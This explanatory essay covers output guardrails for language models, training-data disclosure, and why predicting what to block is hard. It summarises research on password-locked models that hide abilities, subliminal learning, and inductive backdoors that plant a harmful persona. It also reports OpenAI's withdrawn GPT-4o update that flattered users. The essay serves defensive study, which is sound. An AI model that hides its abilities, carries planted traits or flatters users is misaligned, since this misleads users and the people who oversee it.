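# Output guardrails for language models and the problem of predicting what to block

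## What an output guardrail is

An output guardrail is a check outside a language model that inspects what the model writes and blocks, replaces or reroutes whatever a set of rules forbids. Companies put guardrails between a model and its users to stop, for example, working malware, instructions for weapons, other people's private data, or advice that a business has no licence to give. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early general definition of a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Dong, Mu and colleagues think the hard part is often deciding what the guardrail should forbid. Regulation differs between countries, and a company's internal tool may need less privacy protection than a public one.

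### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to predict how a text continues. The company that trains the model, its developer, first gathers and cleans the training data, a huge amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand. Post-training then refines the model with more specific examples and with feedback on its answers, often from people.

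The model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore produce different answers. Guardrail builders can't review every answer in advance because the model has no stored list of them, although it can reproduce some memorised passages of its training data word for word or nearly so. Because the model produces the answer token by token, a guardrail can start checking it before it is complete.

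### One request and three safeguards

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on a model that another company trained. The bank is the deployer, an organisation that builds a product on a model it did not train. It has decided that the chatbot must not recommend investments, but a customer asks which shares to buy.

An input filter, which inspects the user's request before the model answers, should catch that easily and keep the question from reaching the model. But the customer might instead write that she has some money left after paying off her credit card, and ask what a sensible person would do with it. Many good answers to that question, such as paying off another card, break no rule, so the filter lets it through.

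Whether the model answers depends on refusal training, in which a developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. This training changes the model's weights to make some continuations less probable, and no separate program checks the result. Developers use it against requests for help with weapons or crime, for example. The developer of the bank's model had no reason to train it against share tips, which are legal and which other customers want, so the model recommends a fund. Refusal training is also unreliable for the requests it does target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from helping with well-known and overtly harmful acts.

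The third safeguard is the output guardrail. It inspects the answer, finds a recommendation to buy a particular fund, and replaces it with a standard message. It can usually catch the recommendation however innocently the customer phrased her question, unless the answer makes sense only alongside the question. If she had asked "fund A or fund B?", the model might have answered "the second, without much hesitation", which doesn't identify a fund on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy built at the AI company Anthropic, the exchange classifier. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to break the rules, and an exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request that led to it. Anthropic's version first scores the request alone and then the answer, in batches of tokens as the model produces them, so it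 serves as both an input filter and an output guardrail.

Refusal training has also shifted towards looking at answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a form of training that focuses on the safety of the answer instead of a yes-or-no classification of the user's intent. OpenAI reported that the answers were safer and more helpful than those of an earlier model with ordinary refusal training. Safe-completions is still a training method that changes the model's weights, and OpenAI tests the model separately from its system-level safeguards. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, the company said it runs its evaluations of disallowed content with those safeguards off, to see how the model behaves without them.

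Users may find it hard to tell a refusal by the model from a block by a guardrail. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "refusal" for both, and only another field identifies the classifier responsible for a block. The difference is large for the bank, because it can add a guardrail this afternoon, but changing the refusal training would mean retraining the model or persuading the developer to do so.

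### The four parts of a guardrail

The first part is the policy, a written statement of what the guardrail forbids and allows in outputs. Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta, comes with a policy of 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies the policy and the model classifies text against it. A policy can also cover much more than danger. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for AI agents, lists both expected and prohibited behaviour, and the prohibited behaviour includes claiming abilities the agent does not have. Anthropic calls the policy behind its classifiers a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that the company uses to generate training examples for the classifier.

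The next part is the detector, which compares an answer with the policy. It can be a list of banned phrases, a classifier, or a second language model instructed to evaluate the first one's answer. A few detectors use the first model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating each token, instead of the answer. One example is a linear probe, which is a very small classifier.

Most detectors return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the guardrail acts. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write this as a simple rule. If y is the answer, S(y) its risk score and τ the threshold, then

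G(y) = y if S(y) ≤ τ, and G(y) = nothing otherwise.

A language model acting as judge may return only "accept" or "reject". It then has no numeric threshold to adjust, and the wording of its instructions determines how strict it is.

The last part of a guardrail is what it does when it blocks something. The simplest action is to show a standard message, like the bank's. Other guardrails delete the offending words or ask the model to try again. Dong and colleagues describe how the open-source tool Guardrails AI generates a corrective prompt and then checks the new answer. A fallback sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Fable models fall back to one older model for offensive cybersecurity and to another for biology, but attempts to extract the model's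 reasoning get no fallback. When the block comes halfway through an answer, the user keeps the text that has already arrived and the fallback model continues from there, as Bricken and colleagues describe. A guardrail that works on a stream of text therefore has to block early, because it cannot take back a forbidden sentence that the user has read.

A deployer has to decide on all four parts before the first user arrives. On the setup form from Databricks, a data-platform company, customers choose whether to check requests or answers, which ready-made category to use or what custom instruction to write, which model does the evaluating, and, for a custom guardrail, whether to block or clean up the text. Databricks also offers a trial mode that records verdicts without enforcing them. Setting the threshold requires sample traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that an early version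 would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Such a sample may not resemble the traffic of a deployer with unusual users, who could check by running the guardrail in trial mode for a while.

### Two kinds of error

A guardrail makes a false positive when it blocks an allowed output and a false negative when it lets a forbidden one through. Google tells developers to expect both from safety classifiers. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that avoiding only one kind is trivial, since a guard that blocks everything has no false negatives and a guard that passes everything has no false positives. Moving the threshold trades some errors of one kind for errors of the other.

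The number of errors of each kind depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real traffic that breaks the policy. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives a million answers and 100 of them break the policy by recommending an investment, so the base rate is 0.01%. Suppose also that the guardrail catches 95% of forbidden answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of allowed ones. These figures are invented, but a detector that achieved them would be good.

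| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers | 95 | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Allowed answers | 1,000 (false positives) | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one block in ten is correct, whereas about nine in ten would be correct if the same detector faced a base rate of 1%. The same effect occurs in other kinds of screening. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that even extremely accurate systems for checking passengers are bound to produce many false positives. The study estimated that a false positive rate of 12.7%, the level it found justifiable in air travel, would require capacity for about 140,000 manual checks a day across the European Union.

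Published figures therefore need careful reading. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. This figure includes every exchange the system would have stopped, rightly or wrongly (the equivalent in the table is 1,095 in a million, or about 0.11%). So the system would have wrongly stopped at most 0.05% of exchanges, but the figure doesn't measure how much forbidden text got through.

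A detector's false positive rate also depends on the text it screens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the same system, reports that the classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. The same guardrail could therefore make far more wrong blocks in a research assistant than in a homework helper.

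False positives and false negatives are both defined relative to the policy. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a false positive is a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and a false negative is a classifier missing content within its scope. If a policy forbids all of virology, blocking a student's harmless question about influenza is correct by these definitions. Error rates measure how well the detector follows the policy, so a guardrail with low error rates may still enforce a bad policy.

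### Who knows what

The people who make these decisions seldom have the same information. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the developer who trains a model is generally not the deployer who serves it or the user who sends it questions. Guardrails add two more parties. One is the guardrail maker, who sells or gives away a detector for use on other companies' models. The other is the outside tester, who is paid or invited to try to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it, a practice called red-teaming. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get forbidden output past the safeguards. They especially look for a universal jailbreak, which works for most forbidden requests in a domain.

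| Party | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data; the model's weights and activations; its behaviour with safeguards off | What each deployer's product is for and what its users expect |
| Deployer | Its own purpose, rules and users; the answers its product gives | The training data; the weights, unless the developer has published them |
| Maker of a guardrail product | Its own detector and the examples that trained it | The training data of the models it will guard; the traffic of each customer |
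| Outside tester | The answers to its own test prompts; often the topics that the safeguard covers | The training data; the detector's scores; ordinary traffic |

One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they train a model, sell access to it and guard it themselves. Published weights are of limited help to a deployer, because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data. Outsiders typically get a summary, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers types and quantities of data.

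So the deployer, the product maker and the tester all work without the training data, while the developer has more of it than anyone could read. This is a reason to doubt that a guardrail can cover everything a model may say, because a designer can only forbid what she thinks of, and the data may contain things that would not occur to her. But a guardrail inspects answers. The bank's guardrail needs a description of investment advice, and a recommendation to buy a fund looks much the same whichever website the model learned it from. Seeing the data would not necessarily reveal what the model can do, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge from them. Copied text is harder to guard against, because the forbidden output is defined by its source.

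## What is known about the training data, and what knowing it would change

The companies that build the most capable language models say little about their training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for use in training. A guardrail designer can infer that the model was trained on much of the public web, which she would have assumed anyway. The description doesn't name the private datasets, and she can't guess what is in them.

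### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though part of the drop may be because 55 of the indicators were new and many of the others had become stricter. Scores for training data were among the lowest. On average, companies met 31% of the 12 indicators on how they acquired their data. Five more indicators cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight met none.

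Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure. But IBM met every indicator on data, so a company can disclose far more than its rivals do. Meeting every indicator would still not give a guardrail designer all the information she needs, because the index mostly covers the five largest sources of each kind, and a single web page with a working recipe for a toxin will never be among them.

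The EU's AI Act requires more detailed disclosure. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For each type of content, the developer picks one of three size bands and names any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used for that type. It also lists the internet domains in the top 10% by amount of content crawled. For commercially licensed data, it only has to state whether it has such licences and what type of content they cover. It has to name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known. Developers do not have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.

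The European Commission designed the form mainly for copyright holders and for people whose personal data a developer may have used, though it also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summaries to judge how diverse the data is. A carefully completed form would still help a guardrail designer a little. If a forum known for harassment were on its list of domains, she could test for that forum's slang. But the list leaves out small sites. It also leaves out everything the developer got from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, because the form treats that archive as a single public dataset.

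Developers have not filled in the form carefully so far. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. The form asks for domain names, but the company lists types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". A designer who worries about chemical weapons should therefore assume that the model was trained on chemistry patents, but she can't tell which ones. OpenAI also mentions filtering for safety but doesn't explain what the filters removed.

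OpenAI is not unusual. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects these summaries and grades them from A+ to F. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method, which uses 242 measures. When the EU began to enforce the rule in August 2026, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not state which version of Common Crawl they used, so nobody can look up the pages. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and the lab could find no summary for another 46 models that seem to need one.

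The table shows some of the index's data scores for each company's main model in 2025 alongside the lab's grades for a more recent model. "Usefulness" means whether people can act on the information, for example to enforce a copyright.

| Developer | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Recent model | Transparency of EU summary | Usefulness of EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | Granite 4.2 | none found | none found |
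| Google | 33% | 0% | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | Grok 4.5 | C | C |

The best grades went to small developers that few deployers will have heard of, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

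California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, it covers the sources and owners of the datasets and the number and types of data points. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs and names no dataset. It says data collection began in about 2018, but the company's European summary gives about March 2013 for crawled data. Neither document explains the difference. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

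The Californian law may not survive. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. The case then went to an appeals court. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), xAI claims that even material it obtained from others is now its own protected information, and a ruling was expected later in 2026. Even if the law survives, it requires a high-level summary, from which a designer can't learn whether the model was trained on a particular dangerous document.

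### The argument from hidden data

It is tempting to conclude that outsiders cannot build a reliable guardrail until developers publish their data. As an argument, this runs:

1. A guardrail blocks only what its policy and its detector cover, and someone has to settle both before the model answers.
2. To cover every forbidden output, the designer has to know what the model might say.
3. What the model might say depends on its training data.
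4. The designer cannot inspect the training data.
5. So the designer cannot cover every forbidden output, and the hidden data is the reason.

The disclosures show that the fourth premise is true of almost every deployer and guardrail maker. The exceptions are developers that guard their own models and anyone who uses one of the few models with published training data. These cases help test the argument, because if hidden data were the main obstacle, a developer should find it fairly easy to predict what its own model will say.

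The first premise is also true, but a policy covers kinds of output, and a kind can include sentences that nobody has ever written. Suppose a fund opened this morning, long after the bank's chatbot and its guardrail were trained. A customer pastes in the fund's brochure, and the chatbot recommends buying. A good classifier has learned to recognize recommendations, so it catches this one even though the fund appears in neither model's training data.

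That example also weakens the second premise. The designer didn't know that the model might recommend this fund. She only needed to know that it could recommend funds and that such recommendations were unwelcome. How widely this applies depends on the kind of output, which the next part discusses.

The third premise is half true. Training data matters a great deal, but so do post-training, the user's request, and any documents that the software fetches and adds to the request. The bank's chatbot, for example, can repeat a brochure that was never in any training data. The European Commission's form does not require information about these documents, although the Commission acknowledges that their influence on the output "may be significant".

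Deciding what to block is also hard because people disagree about what the rules should be. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that filtering helps enforce a set of rules but doesn't settle which rules to have. Two people who had read all the training data could still disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock.

### Three kinds of forbidden output

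Some text is forbidden for its meaning, including threats, encouragement of self-harm, working instructions for a bomb, and investment advice such as the bank's fund recommendations. The source of the text doesn't matter, so the designer needs good examples and knowledge of the subject rather than the training data. For example, a chemist can describe the steps that turn a harmless discussion of pesticides into a recipe for a nerve agent, and that description applies to any model.

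This works less well when the relevant knowledge is secret, as in the dispute over a classifier for nuclear weapons information, because the designer lacks the knowledge to recognise the harm. It also fails when the meaning is split between several innocent-looking answers, because her detector doesn't cover enough of the conversation. A list of the websites in the training data wouldn't help much with either problem.

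Other text is forbidden because it matches a source. A reader who hasn't read a recent novel can't tell that the model copied a paragraph from it. The same goes for software code under a restrictive licence. Personal data is a mixed case. A detector can recognise a phone number by its form, but it can't tell from the form whether the number belongs to a real person who never published it or the model made it up.

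To catch a copy, a guardrail needs something to compare the answer with, and filters for memorised text work this way. The training data would be ideal for this, so the argument from hidden data is strongest here. But a guardrail could catch some copies without it. If a publisher supplied its catalogue, the guardrail could block long matches with those books whether or not the model trained on them. It would miss books from publishers that didn't take part.

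The last kind is harm that nobody listed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of excessive agreement before, but that none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model checked for it specifically. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

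OpenAI had all of the training data and still released the update. Reading the data would hardly have helped, because a single thumbs-up on a kind answer is harmless and the problem came from the combined effect of millions of ratings. An outsider would have been worse placed than OpenAI, mainly because OpenAI could test the model earlier. The search for unlisted harms is limited by what people think to look for, and published data gives them more places to look but doesn't identify what is dangerous.

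### What outsiders can learn by asking

A deployer who can't see the training data can still test the model with prompts. This is the easiest way to find out what it might output, and for the bank it's often enough. A tester spends a day asking about shares, pensions and debts in many different ways. If the chatbot recommends a fund, the tester has proof that it can, and an example for the detector.

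Questioning a model can also reveal a little about its training data. A model that continues an obscure poem word for word has almost certainly trained on a copy of it, and a model that knows an election result must have had a source from after the vote. But the methods for deciding whether a model trained on an ordinary document are weak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on models with public training data, where the answers could be checked, and most did barely better than guessing. One reason is that a large model usually trains on each document only once or a few times, which leaves little trace. Another is that documents outside the training data often overlap heavily with documents in it.

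A failure to get something out of a model is much weaker evidence than a success. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a forbidden answer appears with probability p each time someone asks a certain kind of question. The probability that it never appears in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chatbot gives a forbidden answer with probability 0.0003 on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 attempts is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot answers a million questions of that kind a day, this result is compatible with up to about 300 forbidden answers a day.

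The calculation also assumes that real users ask the same sort of question as the tester. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues showed how badly this assumption can fail in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the request contained a password. A tester without the password would have seen poor answers and might have concluded that the models lacked the ability. But further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully restore it.

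Those researchers hid the abilities on purpose, and an ordinary model has no password. But it may still answer badly in English and well in another language, or fail at a task until someone breaks it into steps. Refusal training makes testing harder for outsiders, who may see only a refusal where a developer could run the model without its safeguards and see what it knows. A designer should therefore take a successful test as evidence that the model has an ability, but assume that a failed test mainly reflects how the model was tested.

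### What access to the data allows

In practice, access to the training data means being able to search it, classify it with software and train models on altered versions of it. No one could read it all, since ten trillion tokens of English is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person about 57,000 years at 250 words a minute without sleep.

The best example of search comes from Ai2, a research institute that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's tool for finding stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in that data. The tool keeps the longest matches that are also unusual, since a common phrase like "on the other hand" would match millions of documents. It then retrieves documents containing each match and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. An index prepared beforehand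 lets it search several trillion tokens within seconds.

For copied text, the tool is close to what a guardrail designer would want. If the model produces a suspicious paragraph, she can find out whether it was in the training data and whose it was. The tool is less useful for explaining why the model said something. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document need not have caused the answer, and the tool misses any source that the model paraphrased. It also only traces answers the model has already given, so the designer can't use it to find everything harmful that the model might say later.

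Whoever controls training can go further and remove dangerous material from the data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to find documents that might be relevant, then a classifier to choose which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

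On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the models with the strongest filtering scored close to chance, with no noticeable loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models were far more resistant to recovering the knowledge than models that had received only safety training after pretraining. This resistance is especially valuable for models with published weights, because users can switch off an output guardrail.

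The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance in the request or through a search tool, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. The filtered models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger model might work out more from the remaining training data.

Anthropic got a weaker effect from a similar idea. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find and remove texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the fair comparison is between the margins above chance:

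(33.7 − 25) − (30.8 − 25) = 2.9 points, which is a third of the original 8.7.

The models did not get significantly worse at harmless tasks. The two studies' results show that removing the documents a classifier recognises as dangerous can leave much of the measured knowledge in place. The studies used different models, filters and tests, so we can't tell from the gap between their results which filter was better.

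Both teams also needed a description of what counted as dangerous and a classifier that followed it before they could remove anything. These are the first two parts of a guardrail, applied earlier, to the training data. A filter on training data misses the harms that its makers didn't list, just as a filter on outputs does. It also removes harmless material, and that mistake is harder to undo. A bank that finds its guardrail blocking answers about savings accounts can loosen the rule the same day, but a developer who removed too much virology has to go back and train the model on what was removed.

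### Facts that no document states

Even if a developer published all its training data and someone could search it for every dangerous statement, the model might still output a dangerous statement that appears nowhere in the data, because models can combine scattered pieces of evidence during training.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far behind the best models. They further trained a finished model on short texts that gave only the distances between an unnamed place, "City 50337", and known cities. When later asked ordinary questions, such as which country City 50337 is in, the model could answer that the city was Paris and use this in further answers. The prompts did not include the distances, and the researchers did not let the model write out any reasoning before it answered.

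The distances do contain the answer, for anyone who puts them together. On a globe, all the points at a given distance from New York form a circle. The distance d between two places with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and a difference in longitude of Δλ satisfies

cos(d/R) = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ,

where R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km. Take real distances for Paris as an illustration. If City 50337 is 5,840 km from New York and 9,710 km from Tokyo, it must lie where two circles cross. They cross at Paris and at a point in the empty Pacific, far to the southwest of Mexico. A third distance, 4,700 km from Lagos, rules out the Pacific. So three harmless sentences in three separate documents identify the city, and none of them would alarm a reader who was looking for its name.

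Nobody knows whether the model used geometry like this. It was trained to predict distances, and storing "City 50337 is Paris" in its weights would be an efficient way to do so, since it had already learned where Paris was. Treutlein and colleagues found similar results with other hidden facts. A model trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased, and one trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write out the function that connected them.

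The effect was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for complicated facts. The researchers also gave the models a concentrated set of relevant examples, whereas the clues to a dangerous fact might be few and scattered in ordinary training data. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of inference is possible, but not how often it happens.

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who someone's spouse was and where the spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of the person's spouse immediately, but they often succeeded when they could reason in writing first. This limit gives little protection now, because most leading models reason at length before they answer and can use that reasoning to recall two harmless facts separately and combine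 them.

Later experiments found effects that would be even harder to spot by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that didn't follow a strict format, then trained a second model on the rest, which contained no visible reference to owls. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. The same method passed on harmful tendencies.

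Developers train models on the output of other models. OpenAI reports that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. But Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when the two models had started from the same or closely matched weights, and OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. The owl experiment is therefore a reason to be careful with synthetic data, but not evidence that GPT-6 Astra picked up hidden traits.

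Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested a case closer to a realistic danger in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes, such as a liking for Wagner. Each was harmless and none identified anyone, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. A model trained on them took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A reviewer who checked each question and answer separately would have approved all 90.

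These results weaken the case for auditing training data more than the case for checking outputs. An auditor who searched the texts about City 50337 for "Paris" would find nothing. A guardrail with a rule against naming the city would catch the word as soon as the model wrote it, however the model had worked it out. But someone would first have to realise that the city's identity was worth protecting, and write the rule.

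## Writing down what must be blocked

A deployer that has found something to block must describe it well enough for a detector to recognise it. The deployer can adopt a fixed list of hazards that comes with the detector, write a constitution and train a classifier from it, or write a policy that a general-purpose guard model reads each time it judges an answer. This choice largely determines who writes the rules and how long they take to change.

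### Lists, constitutions and policies supplied at run time

Llama Guard uses a predefined list of 14 categories, up from six in Meta's first version in 2023. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, and Meta added the one on code interpreters. The guard model receives the conversation and the list, then returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Deployers can drop or reword categories, but a reworded category may work less well because Meta trained the model on the original definitions.

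A shared list saves work and lets buyers compare products. MLCommons uses a similar set of 12 hazards in AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chatbots give hazardous answers. It treats two of them, sexual content and specialised advice, as contextual because they may be acceptable in some products but not others.

Llama Guard's category for specialised advice includes financial, medical and legal advice, so it would partly cover the bank's rule about investments from the earlier example. But it might also flag a tip about paying off a credit card, which the bank wants its chatbot to give. No category on the list covers a chatbot that promises a customer a mortgage.

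In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski criticise predefined categories more broadly. They argue that legal risk usually comes from context, and that a chatbot can give misleading financial guidance or discriminate against a protected group without using a single banned word. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor that has an interest in companies wanting more than guardrails. They are right about keyword filters and short lists, but a deployer can fix some of the gaps by writing a better policy. The bank's policy, for example, can describe a misleading promise about a mortgage. Discrimination is harder to cover, because a polite answer that steers one customer towards a more expensive loan looks normal by itself. Rules that check single answers will miss the pattern, which appears only when somebody compares the answers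 that different groups received.

A constitution is usually narrower than a list of hazards and much more detailed. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous subjects use one that describes classes of forbidden content and classes of allowed content. The company's own illustration is that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed classes are there because a classifier that has seen only forbidden chemistry may learn to block chemistry. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for the document that sets out how Claude itself should behave, which is a separate text.)

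A change to the constitution has no effect until someone generates new training examples from it and retrains the classifier. This process is acceptable for a developer guarding a few very dangerous subjects, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its biology rules for Claude Fable 5. A bank that wants to change one sentence of its rules within a few hours needs a faster method.

OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the deployer's policy each time it judges a text and reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI advises writing the policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and examples near the boundary. DynaGuard, a family of guard models released the same year by a team led from the University of Maryland, works on the same principle. The team trained it on tens of thousands of policies, many of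 them ordinary business rules, so that it would learn to follow unfamiliar policies instead of memorising one set of hazards.

A changed policy then takes effect with the next answer. But reading and reasoning about the policy every time costs money and delays the answer. OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The deployer also has to write the policy, which is harder than it looks.

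### One rule and two writers

Suppose the bank starts with one sentence: the chatbot must not recommend investments. A guard model could try to apply it, but it would have to guess what counts as an investment and what counts as recommending one. A fuller version might read:

- An investment is anything a customer can buy whose value may fall, such as a share, a bond, a fund or a cryptocurrency. A savings account is not an investment.
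- Forbidden: telling the customer to buy, sell or keep a particular investment, or telling her which of several would suit her better.
- Allowed: explaining how a kind of investment works, stating published facts about one, and giving advice about debts, budgets and savings accounts.

The bank gives this to its compliance officer, who has to answer to the regulator, and to its head of customer service, who gets the complaints when the chatbot doesn't help customers. Each marks the same five answers.

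| Answer from the chatbot | Compliance officer | Head of customer service |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay off the credit card before you invest anything." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I can't give advice, but savers like you do well with the Hartwell fund." | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Most people your age hold more shares than bonds." | Forbidden, because she will take it as advice | Allowed, because it names no investment |
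| "Both funds track the same index. One charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.1%." | Forbidden, because it leaves only one sensible choice | Allowed, because the fees are published facts |
| "Don't put next month's rent into cryptocurrency." | Forbidden, because advice against buying is still advice | Allowed, because nobody could object to it |

Both have read the policy carefully. They disagree because the officer fears a fine and the head of customer service fears an unhelpful chatbot, and the policy doesn't specify how much of one risk the bank will accept to reduce the other. The bank can settle each case by adding it to the policy as an example. But if it sides with the officer on fees, the guardrail will block answers to "which of these two funds is cheaper?", even though any customer can look this up in the bank's own price list. Somebody then has to decide whether to allow those answers.

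Disagreements like these limit how accurate any detector can appear. Suppose the officer and the head of customer service mark the same 200 answers. Both allow 170 and both forbid 10. The officer alone forbids another 15, and the head of customer service alone forbids another 5. They agree on 90% of all the answers, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them wants to block.

If a detector copied the officer perfectly, the head of customer service would still find that it wrongly blocked 15 of the 185 answers he would allow, or about 8%, and missed 5 of the 15 he would forbid. Better training would not help, because these errors come from the disagreement between the two people. The bank would be sensible to run this exercise before it pays for a detector, since judging 200 answers might take two people an afternoon.

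### A policy made from secrets

The bank's two writers can read every answer together and argue about it. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, could not do this when they built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency must keep secret many of the facts it knows would help somebody build a bomb, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it held.

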